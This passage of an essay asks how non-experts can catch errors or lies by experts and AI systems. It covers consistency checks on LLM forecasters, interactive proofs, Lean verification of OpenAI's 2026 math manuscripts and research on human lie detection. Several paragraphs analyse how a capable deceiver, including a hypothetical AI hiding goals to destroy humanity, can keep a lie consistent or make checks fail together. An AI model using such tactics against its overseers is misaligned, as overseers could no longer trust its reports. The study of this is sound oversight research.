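| The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than the older model on every condition except the last, which is the most complicated. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether suspects should get bail, and then decided again after each suspect's criminal record was made better or worse. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it changed a refusal into an approval when the record got worse. Someone can object to that without knowing the right bail decision.

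Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the forecasting work to ten conditions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured an inconsistency by how much a gambler could be sure of making from it. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. He takes in $1.20 and pays out at most $1. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving probabilities that add up to 110 percent when they should add up to 100. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on events and their opposites for 58 percent of questions from forecasting websites and 52 percent of questions from news articles.

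The simplest checks reveal less about newer models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models it examined could identify which outcomes excluded or included one another, and described this ability as largely mature. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models generally give probabilities that follow the basic rules when asked for all of them in a single conversation. But according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), forecasting systems that receive each question separately still commonly give forecasts that break elementary rules, such as the rule that a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one.

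These studies used different questions, which may explain part of the difference. The way of asking probably explains some of it too, because a model that can see its earlier answer can make the next one consistent with it. Detectives interview suspects separately for much the same reason, and an examiner can do the same with a single AI system by opening a new conversation for each question.

Current models also still fail harder consistency conditions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability. This law requires, for example, that the chance of a match starting late equal the chance of rain times the chance of a late start if it rains, plus the chance of no rain times the chance of a late start if it doesn't. The least coherent model did about 4.5 times worse than the most coherent, and a model's answer was more likely to be wrong where its incoherence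 persisted.

An inconsistency between two answers doesn't show which one to discard. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) had ten models judge how far the design of a medical study might have distorted its results. Each model gave a judgement directly and also answered smaller questions, which fixed rules turned into a second judgement. In one of the five areas assessed, when GPT-5.1's two judgements conflicted, the direct one was right in 183 cases and the rule-based one in 18. In another area, the direct one was right in 91 cases and the rule-based one in 196. A reader who knew only that the two judgements disagreed would have had no reliable way to choose between them.

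### Whether consistent answers are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Over all ten checks, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and on how they measured inconsistency. They attribute part of this correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, it did better on the checks they had adjusted for, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or predict events more accurately. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite. Its failure rate on opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from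 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

Someone can easily be consistent without knowing anything. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance, for example, will never contradict himself about an event and its opposite. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) found that some small language models avoided contradictions by not giving definite answers. Qwen2.5-3B gave almost none, so it had few contradictions. Phi-2 gave definite answers on 41.7 percent of the examples and broke the rules of logic on 78.9 percent of those. Ranking the models by contradictions alone would have put the least useful one first.

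Making a model more accurate seems to improve its consistency more reliably than making it more consistent improves its accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, even though consistency was not a training goal. The method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* improved both, but it did this by revisiting the model's reasoning on related questions, not by adjusting the numbers alone. This makes sense because fully accurate answers must be consistent, but a set of answers can be consistent and still entirely wrong.

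When two experts disagree, a non-expert can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing which. Suppose two dentists look at X-rays of the same ten teeth, and one finds four cracked teeth while the other finds seven. They must disagree about at least three teeth, so there are at least three mistakes between them. If they had agreed about every tooth, they could both have been right about all ten or wrong about all ten. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) applies this reasoning in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* to 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, for which GPT-4 and a group of human graders had each chosen a winner or declared a tie. Using only the number of times each gave each verdict, with no answer key, he shows that at least one of the two must have been right no more than about 46 percent of the time on at least one of the three verdicts.

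### Do connected facts expose lies?

Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks could also detect lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. Yudkowsky had argued for a similar idea in the essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. Events have causes and effects, so a false claim about one fact tends to conflict with other facts, and a liar who wants to hide the conflict has to lie about those too.

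In his example, a man claims to have been on a business trip. When his questioner asks what it was about, the man says the negotiations are secret. The questioner then offers to call the man's boss to thank him for trusting the man with such work, so the man has to add that his boss is out of the office. The questioner didn't foresee the lie and doesn't know where the man really was, but one phone call might expose it.

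Yudkowsky also imagines lying to a geologist about which beach a pebble came from. The geologist might see immediately that it was the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough, and the liar wouldn't know what had given him away. This shows that liars can fail to imagine all the facts they would need to change. The example is less encouraging for someone whose adviser is lying to her, because then the liar is the expert. A dentist knows much better than his patient what else would be true if a tooth were cracked. She has a better chance of catching lies like the one about the business trip, which anyone can check with a phone call.

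A simple formula shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose a lie has k consequences that the non-expert could check, and each check has an independent probability q of exposing it. She misses the lie only if every check fails, so

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the share of lies that one check catches, is 10 percent, ten checks catch 65 percent of lies and thirty catch 96 percent. Weak checks add up in the same way as rounds of Freivalds' test.

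False alarms add up too. Honest people misremember things, and records contain mistakes. If each check has a 2 percent chance of seeming to contradict an honest adviser, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of thirty checks will. Someone who treats any mismatch as proof of a lie would catch nearly all the liars but also accuse almost half of the honest advisers. She would do better to wait for three mismatches, which would catch 59 percent of the liars and wrongly accuse about 2 percent of the honest advisers.

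Yudkowsky concedes that not all lies come to light, and that many connections between facts are too faint to use. For example, a penny on Earth exerts a tiny pull on the Moon, but observing the Moon is not a practical way to tell whether the penny landed heads or tails. Some readers of the essay thought he still made lying sound harder than it is. One wrote that he could get what he wanted even with blatant lies, because people rarely check them.

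A more serious problem for the argument is that the liar chooses the lie. The formula treats k and q as if they were fixed, but a capable liar can look for a lie that makes both small. Charmoli told patients that painless teeth had cracks visible only on an X-ray, which left them with very little to check. Another reader of the essay gave the example of an AI that had changed its own goals and now aimed eventually to destroy humanity. If it denied this, he couldn't see how anyone would expose the lie from its connections to other facts until the AI acted on the goal. That may be too pessimistic, since the change might leave traces in how the system works, but lies about one's own intentions do have unusually few consequences for other people to check. (An expert who deceives by leaving things out may not say anything false at all, so there might be no false statement to contradict.)

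A capable liar can also keep the lie coherent. Suppose a forecaster believes that a drug has a 20 percent chance of harming the patients who take it, but reports 2 percent. If she also recalculates every related forecast as though she believed the 2 percent figure, her answers will pass all ten of the checks that Paleka and colleagues used. Those checks follow from the rules of probability, which a false set of probabilities can obey as well as a true one. To expose her, someone would have to compare her answers with something she doesn't control, such as hospital records.

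Keeping a false story consistent takes skill, which is the best reason to think that consistency checks will catch some liars. It also makes the checks weakest when the capability gap is widest. GPT-4 contradicted itself less than GPT-3.5-turbo, and Leela contradicted itself less when it could search further. Those results concern mistakes, not lies, and don't measure how well a model could maintain a false story while acting on its true beliefs. But they give no reason to expect that more capable systems will be less consistent.

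The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, and a liar can make them fail together. Suppose a patient has thirty ways to check her dentist's claim, but all rely on his records. If there is an even chance that he has falsified the records, and every check fails when he has, she can catch at most half of his lies, however many checks she adds. With the figures above, her chance of detecting a lie falls from 96 to 48 percent. Charmoli's insurers had this problem, because ten more photographs of a broken tooth would all have shown damage that needed a crown.

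A liar has none of these options against Freivalds' check, because every false product has at least an even chance of failing each round and the coin tosses make the rounds independent. A non-expert can imitate the check to some extent by choosing her questions after the expert has committed to an answer, asking them separately, and checking the replies against sources he couldn't have influenced. That would raise her chances of catching a lie, but she would have no proof that q is at least one half, as there is for Freivalds' check.

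### An error is not yet a lie

A successful check shows only that some answer is wrong. Leela's two estimates of the same chess position could not both be right, but that is no evidence that Leela was trying to mislead anyone. If every contradiction counted as a lie, o1-mini would have lied about more than half of the questions it answered together with their opposites. Some contradictions come from chance variation in a model's output. Fluri and colleagues measured this by asking GPT models exactly the same question several times, and found that chance accounted for less than 20 percent of the large discrepancies they had seen with reworded questions. The rest were more systematic, but honest people also make systematic errors.

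Showing that a dentist lied requires evidence that he didn't believe what he told the patient. His private notes might provide it, if they described the tooth as sound on the day he said it was cracked.

A contradiction can even lower the odds that an expert is lying. Suppose that honest dentists, who talk without preparing, contradict themselves in 10 percent of consultations, while lying dentists, who rehearse their stories, contradict themselves in only 5 percent. If a patient starts with odds of 10 to 90 that her dentist is lying and then catches him in a contradiction, the odds fall to 5 to 90. She still knows that something he told her is wrong, and she should find out what before she lets him drill.

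## Whether checking an answer is easier than finding one

Checking a matrix product by Freivalds' method takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. Many computer scientists and AI researchers expect that for other problems, too, it is easier to check a proposed answer than to produce one, a view they summarize as "verification is easier than generation." If they are right, a non-expert has some hope of detecting an expert's deception even when she could never do the expert's job.

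People mean different things when they say that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Some mean that this is true of every problem, and others that it is true of most problems people meet in practice. Others mean that checking is easy enough to rely on, which is a claim about checking alone. Judging a dental crown is easier than making one, but a patient may still judge it badly. She needs to be able to check her dentist's advice well enough to notice if he is lying.

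### Puzzles with answers that are easy to check

Which of these numbers add up to exactly 1,000?

97, 124, 205, 266, 318, 353, 431, 489

There are 255 possible groups, so finding one that works takes some trial and error. Checking the answer 124 + 205 + 318 + 353 takes a few seconds. With a list of 100 numbers, there would be more than 10³⁰ groups, but checking a proposed group would still take at most 99 additions.

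Computer scientists place this puzzle in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether any group adds up to 1,000, and a group that does is the certificate. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that some puzzles are easy to check but hard to solve.

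They may have overestimated how hard some of these puzzles are. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. This hypothesis is about how slow any method of solving certain problems must be, and it is a stronger conjecture than the claim that P and NP are different. Even if the disproof is correct, it would not show that P and NP are the same.

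If an expert answers "yes" to the number puzzle, a non-expert can catch a lie by checking whether the group he offers adds up to 1,000. But if he answers "no", he has no group to show, and no known type of short proof works for every "no", so he could be hiding a solution he found.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that people infer too much from the complexity class NP. A problem belongs to NP only if its answers are easy to check, so the class can't show that checking is generally easier than finding.

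### Programs that stop

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether computer programs eventually stop or run forever. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that only prints "hello", but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop.

No program can correctly answer, for every program, whether it stops. Suppose there were such a program, H. A programmer could then write a program, D, that runs H on D itself, then runs for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". Either way H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

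This refutes the claim that checking is easier for every problem. But the two tasks also differ in who chooses the program. The writer can pick one she understands, while the checker has to deal with any program she is given. She might be given one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. To know that it never stops, she would need to know that Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century.

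A checker can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. If a program counts down from 1,000 and stops at zero, its author can point out that the count is a whole number and falls by one at each step, so it must reach zero. The Goldbach program would come with no such proof, so the checker would reject it without finding out whether it stops.

If the checker insists on a proof that each program stops, and checks the proofs properly, she never accepts a program that runs for ever, but she rejects some that would have stopped. The sine test makes the opposite kind of mistake, because it lets some wrong answers through. Wrongly rejecting a program is acceptable when any working program will do and she can ask for another.

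### Hidden flaws in ordinary goods

Most practical problems are less clear-cut than whether a program stops. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) says that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks checking solutions is generally easy, while he himself thinks it usually isn't. He suggests that this difference explains most of their other disagreements, including whether people can safely delegate alignment research to AI.

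Wentworth's evidence comes from the things in his own house. He believes that if he thoroughly researched something he had bought, such as a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to have fixed. Because buyers don't notice the flaw, the manufacturer has no reason to spend money on fixing it. For example, his neck often gets sore at his desk, and it takes him some time to work out that his chair and screen are holding it at an awkward angle.

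Several readers replied that this doesn't show that checking is harder than making. One pointed out that people can tell that a water bottle is watertight or a chair is comfortable without being able to make either. Another said he didn't care much about hidden flaws in a refrigerator unless building a better one would be easier than noticing what was wrong with the existing one. A third disputed the description of Christiano's views, saying that Christiano considers it hard to judge whether someone is good at their job.

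These replies seem right that Wentworth has not shown noticing a bad chair to be harder than making a good one. But a buyer needs to notice a chair's flaws before she pays, and she can miss them even if making a good chair would be harder.

Wentworth replies to his critics that one hard-to-check property can be enough to cause disaster if safety depends on it, and his first example is strategic deception. Hidden flaws in ordinary goods, such as chairs, mostly persist through neglect, but a liar can choose where to hide a flaw. Experience with such goods therefore probably makes checking a liar's work look easier than it is.

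The refrigerator is also hard to judge for a reason unrelated to computing power. Everyone knows what a correct answer to the number puzzle must do, but Wentworth has no comparable test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him, given everything he cares about in the long run. He says that even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that it was, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values. One of his readers concluded that choosing a refrigerator isn't in NP because nobody has stated it as a computational problem.

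### Checking a flaw that someone else has found

Some of these difficulties shrink if the non-expert has help. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, considers an AI system that writes a large program. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but a second system can point to a line and give an input on which the program fails. A person can then check the bug report by running the program on that input, which is much easier than finding the bug. In an experiment Leike describes, people who read critiques written by a language model found more flaws in summaries, though he called the effect fairly subtle.

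Leike holds that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and people can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. He allows exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than verifying a signature.

Proving that a program has a bug is like proving that some group in the number puzzle adds up to 1,000, because one example is enough. Proving that it has no bugs is like proving that no group adds up to 1,000. If the second system in Leike's argument reports nothing, the program may be fine, or the system may have missed a bug or chosen not to report it. Leike says that the person might not find all the problems. An attacker needs only one bug to break into the program, so the person who declares it safe has to be right about every line.

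Even the claim that people recognise flaws once someone points them out rests partly on a biased sample. When a critic points out a real flaw and nobody understands the criticism, people tend to record it as a false alarm rather than a flaw they failed to recognise. In software, the critic can partly solve this problem by using the flaw to break into the system, because a client who can't follow the code can still see that a bank account has been emptied. In other fields, such a demonstration may be impossible, or may itself be the harm the client wanted to avoid.

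### Checking by asking questions

In the 1980s computer scientists found a way to check many claims that have no known certificate, including some claims that something does not exist. In their method, called an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrusted expert, called the prover, and catches false claims with high probability.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Take four points joined in a chain, A–B–C–D, and four points in a star, with A joined to each of the others. Both graphs have three lines, but no renaming of the points turns one into the other. Anyone can see this with four points. With 20 points there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to rename them, and two large graphs can look much alike. An expert who claims that two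 graphs are the same can prove it by supplying the renaming. If he claims that they are different, he has nothing so simple to supply, and the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. She tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and draws the result on a new sheet of paper.
3. She shows the expert the drawing and asks which graph it came from.
4. She compares his answer with her coin.

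If the graphs really are different, the drawing matches only one of them, and an expert who can tell them apart will be right every time. Now suppose he is lying and the graphs are the chains A–B–C–D and B–D–A–C, which are the same apart from the names. Four named points can form 12 different chains. Whichever graph the verifier starts with, her drawing is equally likely to be any of the 12, so the expert can't learn anything about the coin from it and has to guess, however clever he is. As in Freivalds' check, she has an even chance of catching him in each round, so he is very unlikely to avoid being caught over many rounds.

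She knows the answer to her own question only because she tossed the coin, and could not have found it by looking at the drawing. A woman who can't taste the difference between two wines can use the same method to test a friend who says he can, by pouring the glasses out of his sight. If he keeps identifying the wines correctly, she should believe that they taste different, though she has not learned which is better.

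Other interactive proofs work by forcing a liar to tell further lies. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check a sum that has too many terms for anyone to add up. A small case shows how it works. Let

g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true total is 9. Suppose the expert claims it is 10.

The verifier asks him to add up over y only and send her the resulting formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 8, which add up to 9, so sending it would show that his claim of 10 is false. He has to send a false formula, such as 8x + 1, whose values of 1 and 9 add up to 10. The verifier then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 40. His formula gives 321, and the true formula gives 281. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance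 that the two formulas would agree at her number was at most one in 101. He is now committed to the claim that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 321. She works out the two terms, 80 and 201, and sees that the claim is false.

With 100 variables, the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Each round removes one variable, so after 100 rounds she has only one value to work out. If she picks from a billion numbers each time, and the formulas are still straight lines, the chance that a false total goes undetected is at most one in ten million. Yudkowsky hoped that lies about the world would force liars into more lies, and this procedure provably has that effect unless the liar is very lucky.

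Adi Shamir extended the method in 1990 and proved that

IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast verifier can check a "yes" by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much more. One PSPACE question is whether, from a given position in the board game Hex, the player about to move can force a win. On a very large board, the winning strategy might be too long for anyone to write down, but an expert with enough computing power could still convince a beginner that it exists.

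The theorem applies only to claims precise enough to state mathematically. The verifier must follow the procedure reliably, with a fair coin and correct arithmetic. Her random choices must be ones the expert can't foresee, and in the graph test she must also hide the results of her coin flips from him. The theorem also assumes that the expert has unlimited computing power, so a real, honest expert may know that something is true and still be unable to answer the verifier's questions. Debate, in which two experts argue opposite sides before a less knowledgeable judge, is partly an attempt to extend the idea to questions that are harder to make precise.

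### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other experts to read, rather than testing one another's claims with randomly chosen questions. Outsiders therefore depend on those experts. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, for research-level problems, "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can run it, and the result doesn't depend on whether the author is honest. Users have to trust the kernel, but they can also use independent checkers. A public benchmark of these checkers went live in 2026, according to Lean's own list of milestones.

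She also has to make sure that the author didn't cheat before the checking started. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author leave a step unproved, and authors can add their own assumptions. A computer can search for both. It is harder to tell whether the theorem in the code is the one she cares about.

Suppose a programmer promises to prove that his program sorts any list of names into alphabetical order. His formal statement requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, so Lean will accept a proof for a program that deletes every name and returns an empty list. He left out, perhaps by accident, the requirement that the output contain the same names as the input. Lean's kernel could not have detected the omission, because the proof contains no mistake, but the customer could have found it by reading the statement carefully.

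Reading a theorem's statement is often far easier than reading its proof. In 2026 an OpenAI model produced a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the written proof fills 199 pages but the formal statement only nine lines. They see little room for trickery in those lines, because the function's definition comes from Lean's standard mathematical library. Understanding the statement still takes some knowledge of mathematics, but much less than following the proof.

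### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

That result was part of a much larger release, which has tested how far machine-checking can replace human judgement. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by an unreleased model. Two months earlier, it had published ten results on problems open for at least a decade, all with Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Only about 42 percent of the main results in the October release had Lean proofs.

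OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

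Mathematicians have been more confident about the results with Lean proofs. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that nobody has verified in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a Lean specialist, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found only seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He warned that acceptance would take time.

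A proof can also be uncertain because it relies on other unverified results. One manuscript claims that no procedure can determine, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it on 10 October. Someone who checked the whole proof would still not know whether the conclusion was true. Some of the results in the release had formal statements, but Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed that these matched the original problems.

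A further difficulty is that computer-checked code may not match the written proof it accompanies. OpenAI had earlier published a long written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, together with a version in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they were different proofs. For example, one step in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest step in the code needs five. The code therefore proves a weaker version of that step and does not verify the written one.

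They illustrate how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0 the original expression equals 1 but the factorised one equals −1, so anyone can see that the factorisation is wrong. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code proved the theorem, but the argument the chatbot had been asked to translate was still wrong.

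This can happen without anyone lying. An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it will repair a bad argument or replace it with another one. But a dishonest author could exploit the gap by attaching a verified theorem to a paper full of unverified claims. Hansen thinks the Navier–Stokes code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

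Knowing that the theorem is true has not satisfied mathematicians either. Most of those who spoke to NPR believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several who had learned very little from it. Complaints about obscurity continued at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October. By then OpenAI had also announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous problem. The company was withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists was convinced it was correct. Outsiders can't check the proof yet, so they have to rely on OpenAI and the committee.

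### Which expert claims have these properties

Mathematical claims are unusually easy to check, because an expert can often provide evidence that settles the question without anyone having to trust him. Non-experts have to use more of their own judgment when they check other kinds of claims.

| The expert's claim | What he can supply | What she must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Some of these numbers add up to 1,000 | The numbers | Only the addition |
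| This program has a bug | An input that makes it fail | Whether the result counts as a failure |
| This theorem is true | A Lean proof | Whether the formal statement says what she thinks it says |
| This program is secure | A proof that it meets a specification | Whether the specification rules out every attack that matters |
| This tooth needs a crown | An X-ray and his opinion | What would happen to the tooth without one |

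Parts of medicine allow something like the graph test. A doctor who suspects that a laboratory is making up its results can send it two tubes from the same blood sample under different names. A laboratory that never runs the tests doesn't know which tubes match, so it will probably report different numbers for them. But if it runs the tests properly and then doubles every number, the two results will still match and the doctor won't detect the deception.

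Most medical advice is harder to check because, as with the slow poison, a patient can't see what would have happened without the treatment. Published research often doesn't settle whether the advice is good. Wentworth gives the example of a paper claiming that a certain protein controls inflammation during skull surgery. He could look for signs of invented data or misused statistics, but he doesn't think the paper alone contains enough information for him to tell whether its result is right.

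Political and strategic advice has the same problem, and the people involved often disagree about what counts as success. Leike thinks evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, but doubts that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if each of 100 workers does their part correctly. When it fails, one of them can't tell whether his own part was to blame. A government that follows its advisers and ends up in a recession has a similar problem, and it also can't know whether other advice would have led to a worse recession.

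More computing power would not produce a certificate in any of these cases, because nobody has stated exactly what the certificate would have to prove. For the same reason, a non-expert can't protect herself by rejecting every claim that comes without proof. Charmoli could not have proved that a healthy tooth needed a crown, but an honest dentist usually can't prove that a cracked tooth needs one either.

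## Signs of lying in the speaker, and lies that later events expose

A patient who can't check what her dentist says can still watch him while he says it, and most people believe this would help her spot a lie. For *A World of Lies* (2006), the psychologist Charles Bond and his collaborators, the Global Deception Research Team, asked 2,320 people in 58 countries, "How can you tell when people are lying?" About 64 percent answered that liars avoid eye contact. Roughly a quarter mentioned nervousness, and similar shares mentioned incoherent speech and body movements. In a second survey, in 63 countries, 72 percent agreed that liars make less eye contact, and about 65 percent agreed that they shift their posture more than usual. Such beliefs are very old. In a description from 900 BC, a liar shivers and rubs his big toe along the ground.

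Very few people mentioned anything outside the speaker's behaviour. Motives and circumstances made up 0.33 percent of the answers to the open question, and confessions 0.10 percent.

Looking away, the most popular sign of lying, doesn't work. The philosopher Graham reviews decades of experiments in *Deception detection research* and reports that liars look away about as much as honest people do. Two other signs, a higher voice and wider pupils, may be real but are weak. Graham compares them to height. Men are taller than women on average, but someone who knows only which of two people is taller can't be sure which is the man.

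### Slightly better than tossing a coin

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 short messages from 16 strangers. Usually half of the messages were lies, so guessing would have been right half the time. The judges had no special equipment or training and had to decide on the spot.

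In the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people judging whether a speaker was lying were right about 54 percent of the time. They correctly identified 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the truths. Average accuracy in individual studies ranged from 31 to 73 percent, but the extreme results came from small studies, and Bond and DePaulo attribute them mostly to chance.

In 19 studies, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose work exposes them to lies were no better than ordinary people at spotting lies in the same messages. People who could hear what the speaker said were right 53 or 54 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent for people who saw a silent video. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying.

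Being more suspicious doesn't help much either. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to mistake more truths for lies. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in how readily people called something a lie, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

At these rates, a listener's judgements are even less useful when lies are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are lies and she performs at the average level. She flags 47 percent of the 10 lies, or 4.7, and 39 percent of the 90 truths, or 35.1. About 12 percent of the 39.8 statements she flags are therefore lies, barely more than the 10 percent of all statements that are lies. If she doesn't flag a statement, the probability that it is a lie falls only to about 9 percent. She is right about 60 statements in 100, but she would have been right about 90 if she had believed everyone.

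Her hit rate would have to be nine times her false-alarm rate for a flag to mean that a lie was as likely as not, but it is only 1.2 times as high. Twelve independent flags on the same adviser would bring the odds to about even, but the flags are unlikely to be independent, because an adviser who looks shifty one day will probably look shifty the next.

### Honest-looking liars

One objection to these experiments is that the lies are trivial. A student who lies because a researcher told him to has nothing to hide and little to fear. Bond and DePaulo did include studies of murderers' lies and criminal interrogations, and the communication researcher Timothy Levine designed an experiment to meet the objection. Graham describes Levine's experiment in detail.

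Students played a trivia game for money, each with a partner who was secretly working for Levine. The experimenter left the room on a pretext, and the partner suggested looking up the answers in a folder. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it to an interviewer afterwards. These liars had chosen to lie and had broken their university's honour code. Another 127 students watched recordings of the interviews and correctly judged about 56 percent of the honest denials and 53 percent of the dishonest ones.

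The judges did far better with true confessions, getting 95 percent right. But when students who had not cheated recorded false confessions at Levine's request, the judges were right about only 12 percent. They seem to have reasoned that nobody would admit to cheating without having done it. That is a sensible inference from people's motives, and it depends little on how the students looked or sounded.

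Levine also found that some people come across as honest whether or not they are lying, and others as dishonest even when they are telling the truth. The people who seemed honest were confident, friendly and engaged, and gave plausible explanations, while those who seemed dishonest were hesitant and tense. Judges were very accurate when Levine chose recordings in which honest-seeming people told the truth and dishonest-seeming people lied, and very inaccurate when he chose recordings in which the reverse was true.

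*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a meta-analysis, found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A skilled expert gives the opposite impression. A dentist who has explained X-rays to thousands of patients will usually be confident and fluent, and have a plausible explanation ready. If patients judge dentists in the same way, they will be more suspicious of an honest beginner who stumbles over his words than of an experienced dentist who is lying.

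People also choose whether to lie. Graham suggests that those who blush and stammer learn not to, while those who seem honest learn that they can get away with it. Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, appeared trustworthy to professional investors for years.

Nearly all of this research concerns lies that speakers told about themselves, such as their opinions, feelings or past actions. None of the averages comes from patients judging dentists, but there is no obvious reason a wide capability gap would make it easier to tell from a speaker's face that they are lying.

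### Why people believe what they hear

According to Levine's (2014) truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest, usually without considering the alternative. This makes communication efficient and, since most people are honest most of the time, generally leads to true beliefs. It also leaves people vulnerable to the occasional liar.

Hearers can abandon the presumption. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, list the triggers that Levine proposes. A hearer may notice that the speaker has a motive to lie, or that he behaves as people expect liars to behave. His statements may conflict with one another or with something she knows, or a third person may warn her. If a trigger is strong enough, she starts to examine what he said. This can happen long after he said it.

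Surveys give the theory some support. In one, 1,000 American adults reported an average of 1.65 lies a day, but most people lie rarely and a few lie a great deal. Most of the lies reported in such surveys are white lies. A patient can't infer from these surveys how often dentists lie about crowns. Bond and DePaulo also point out that liars who can choose where to lie should choose the places where people are most trusting, and a dentist's office is presumably one of them.

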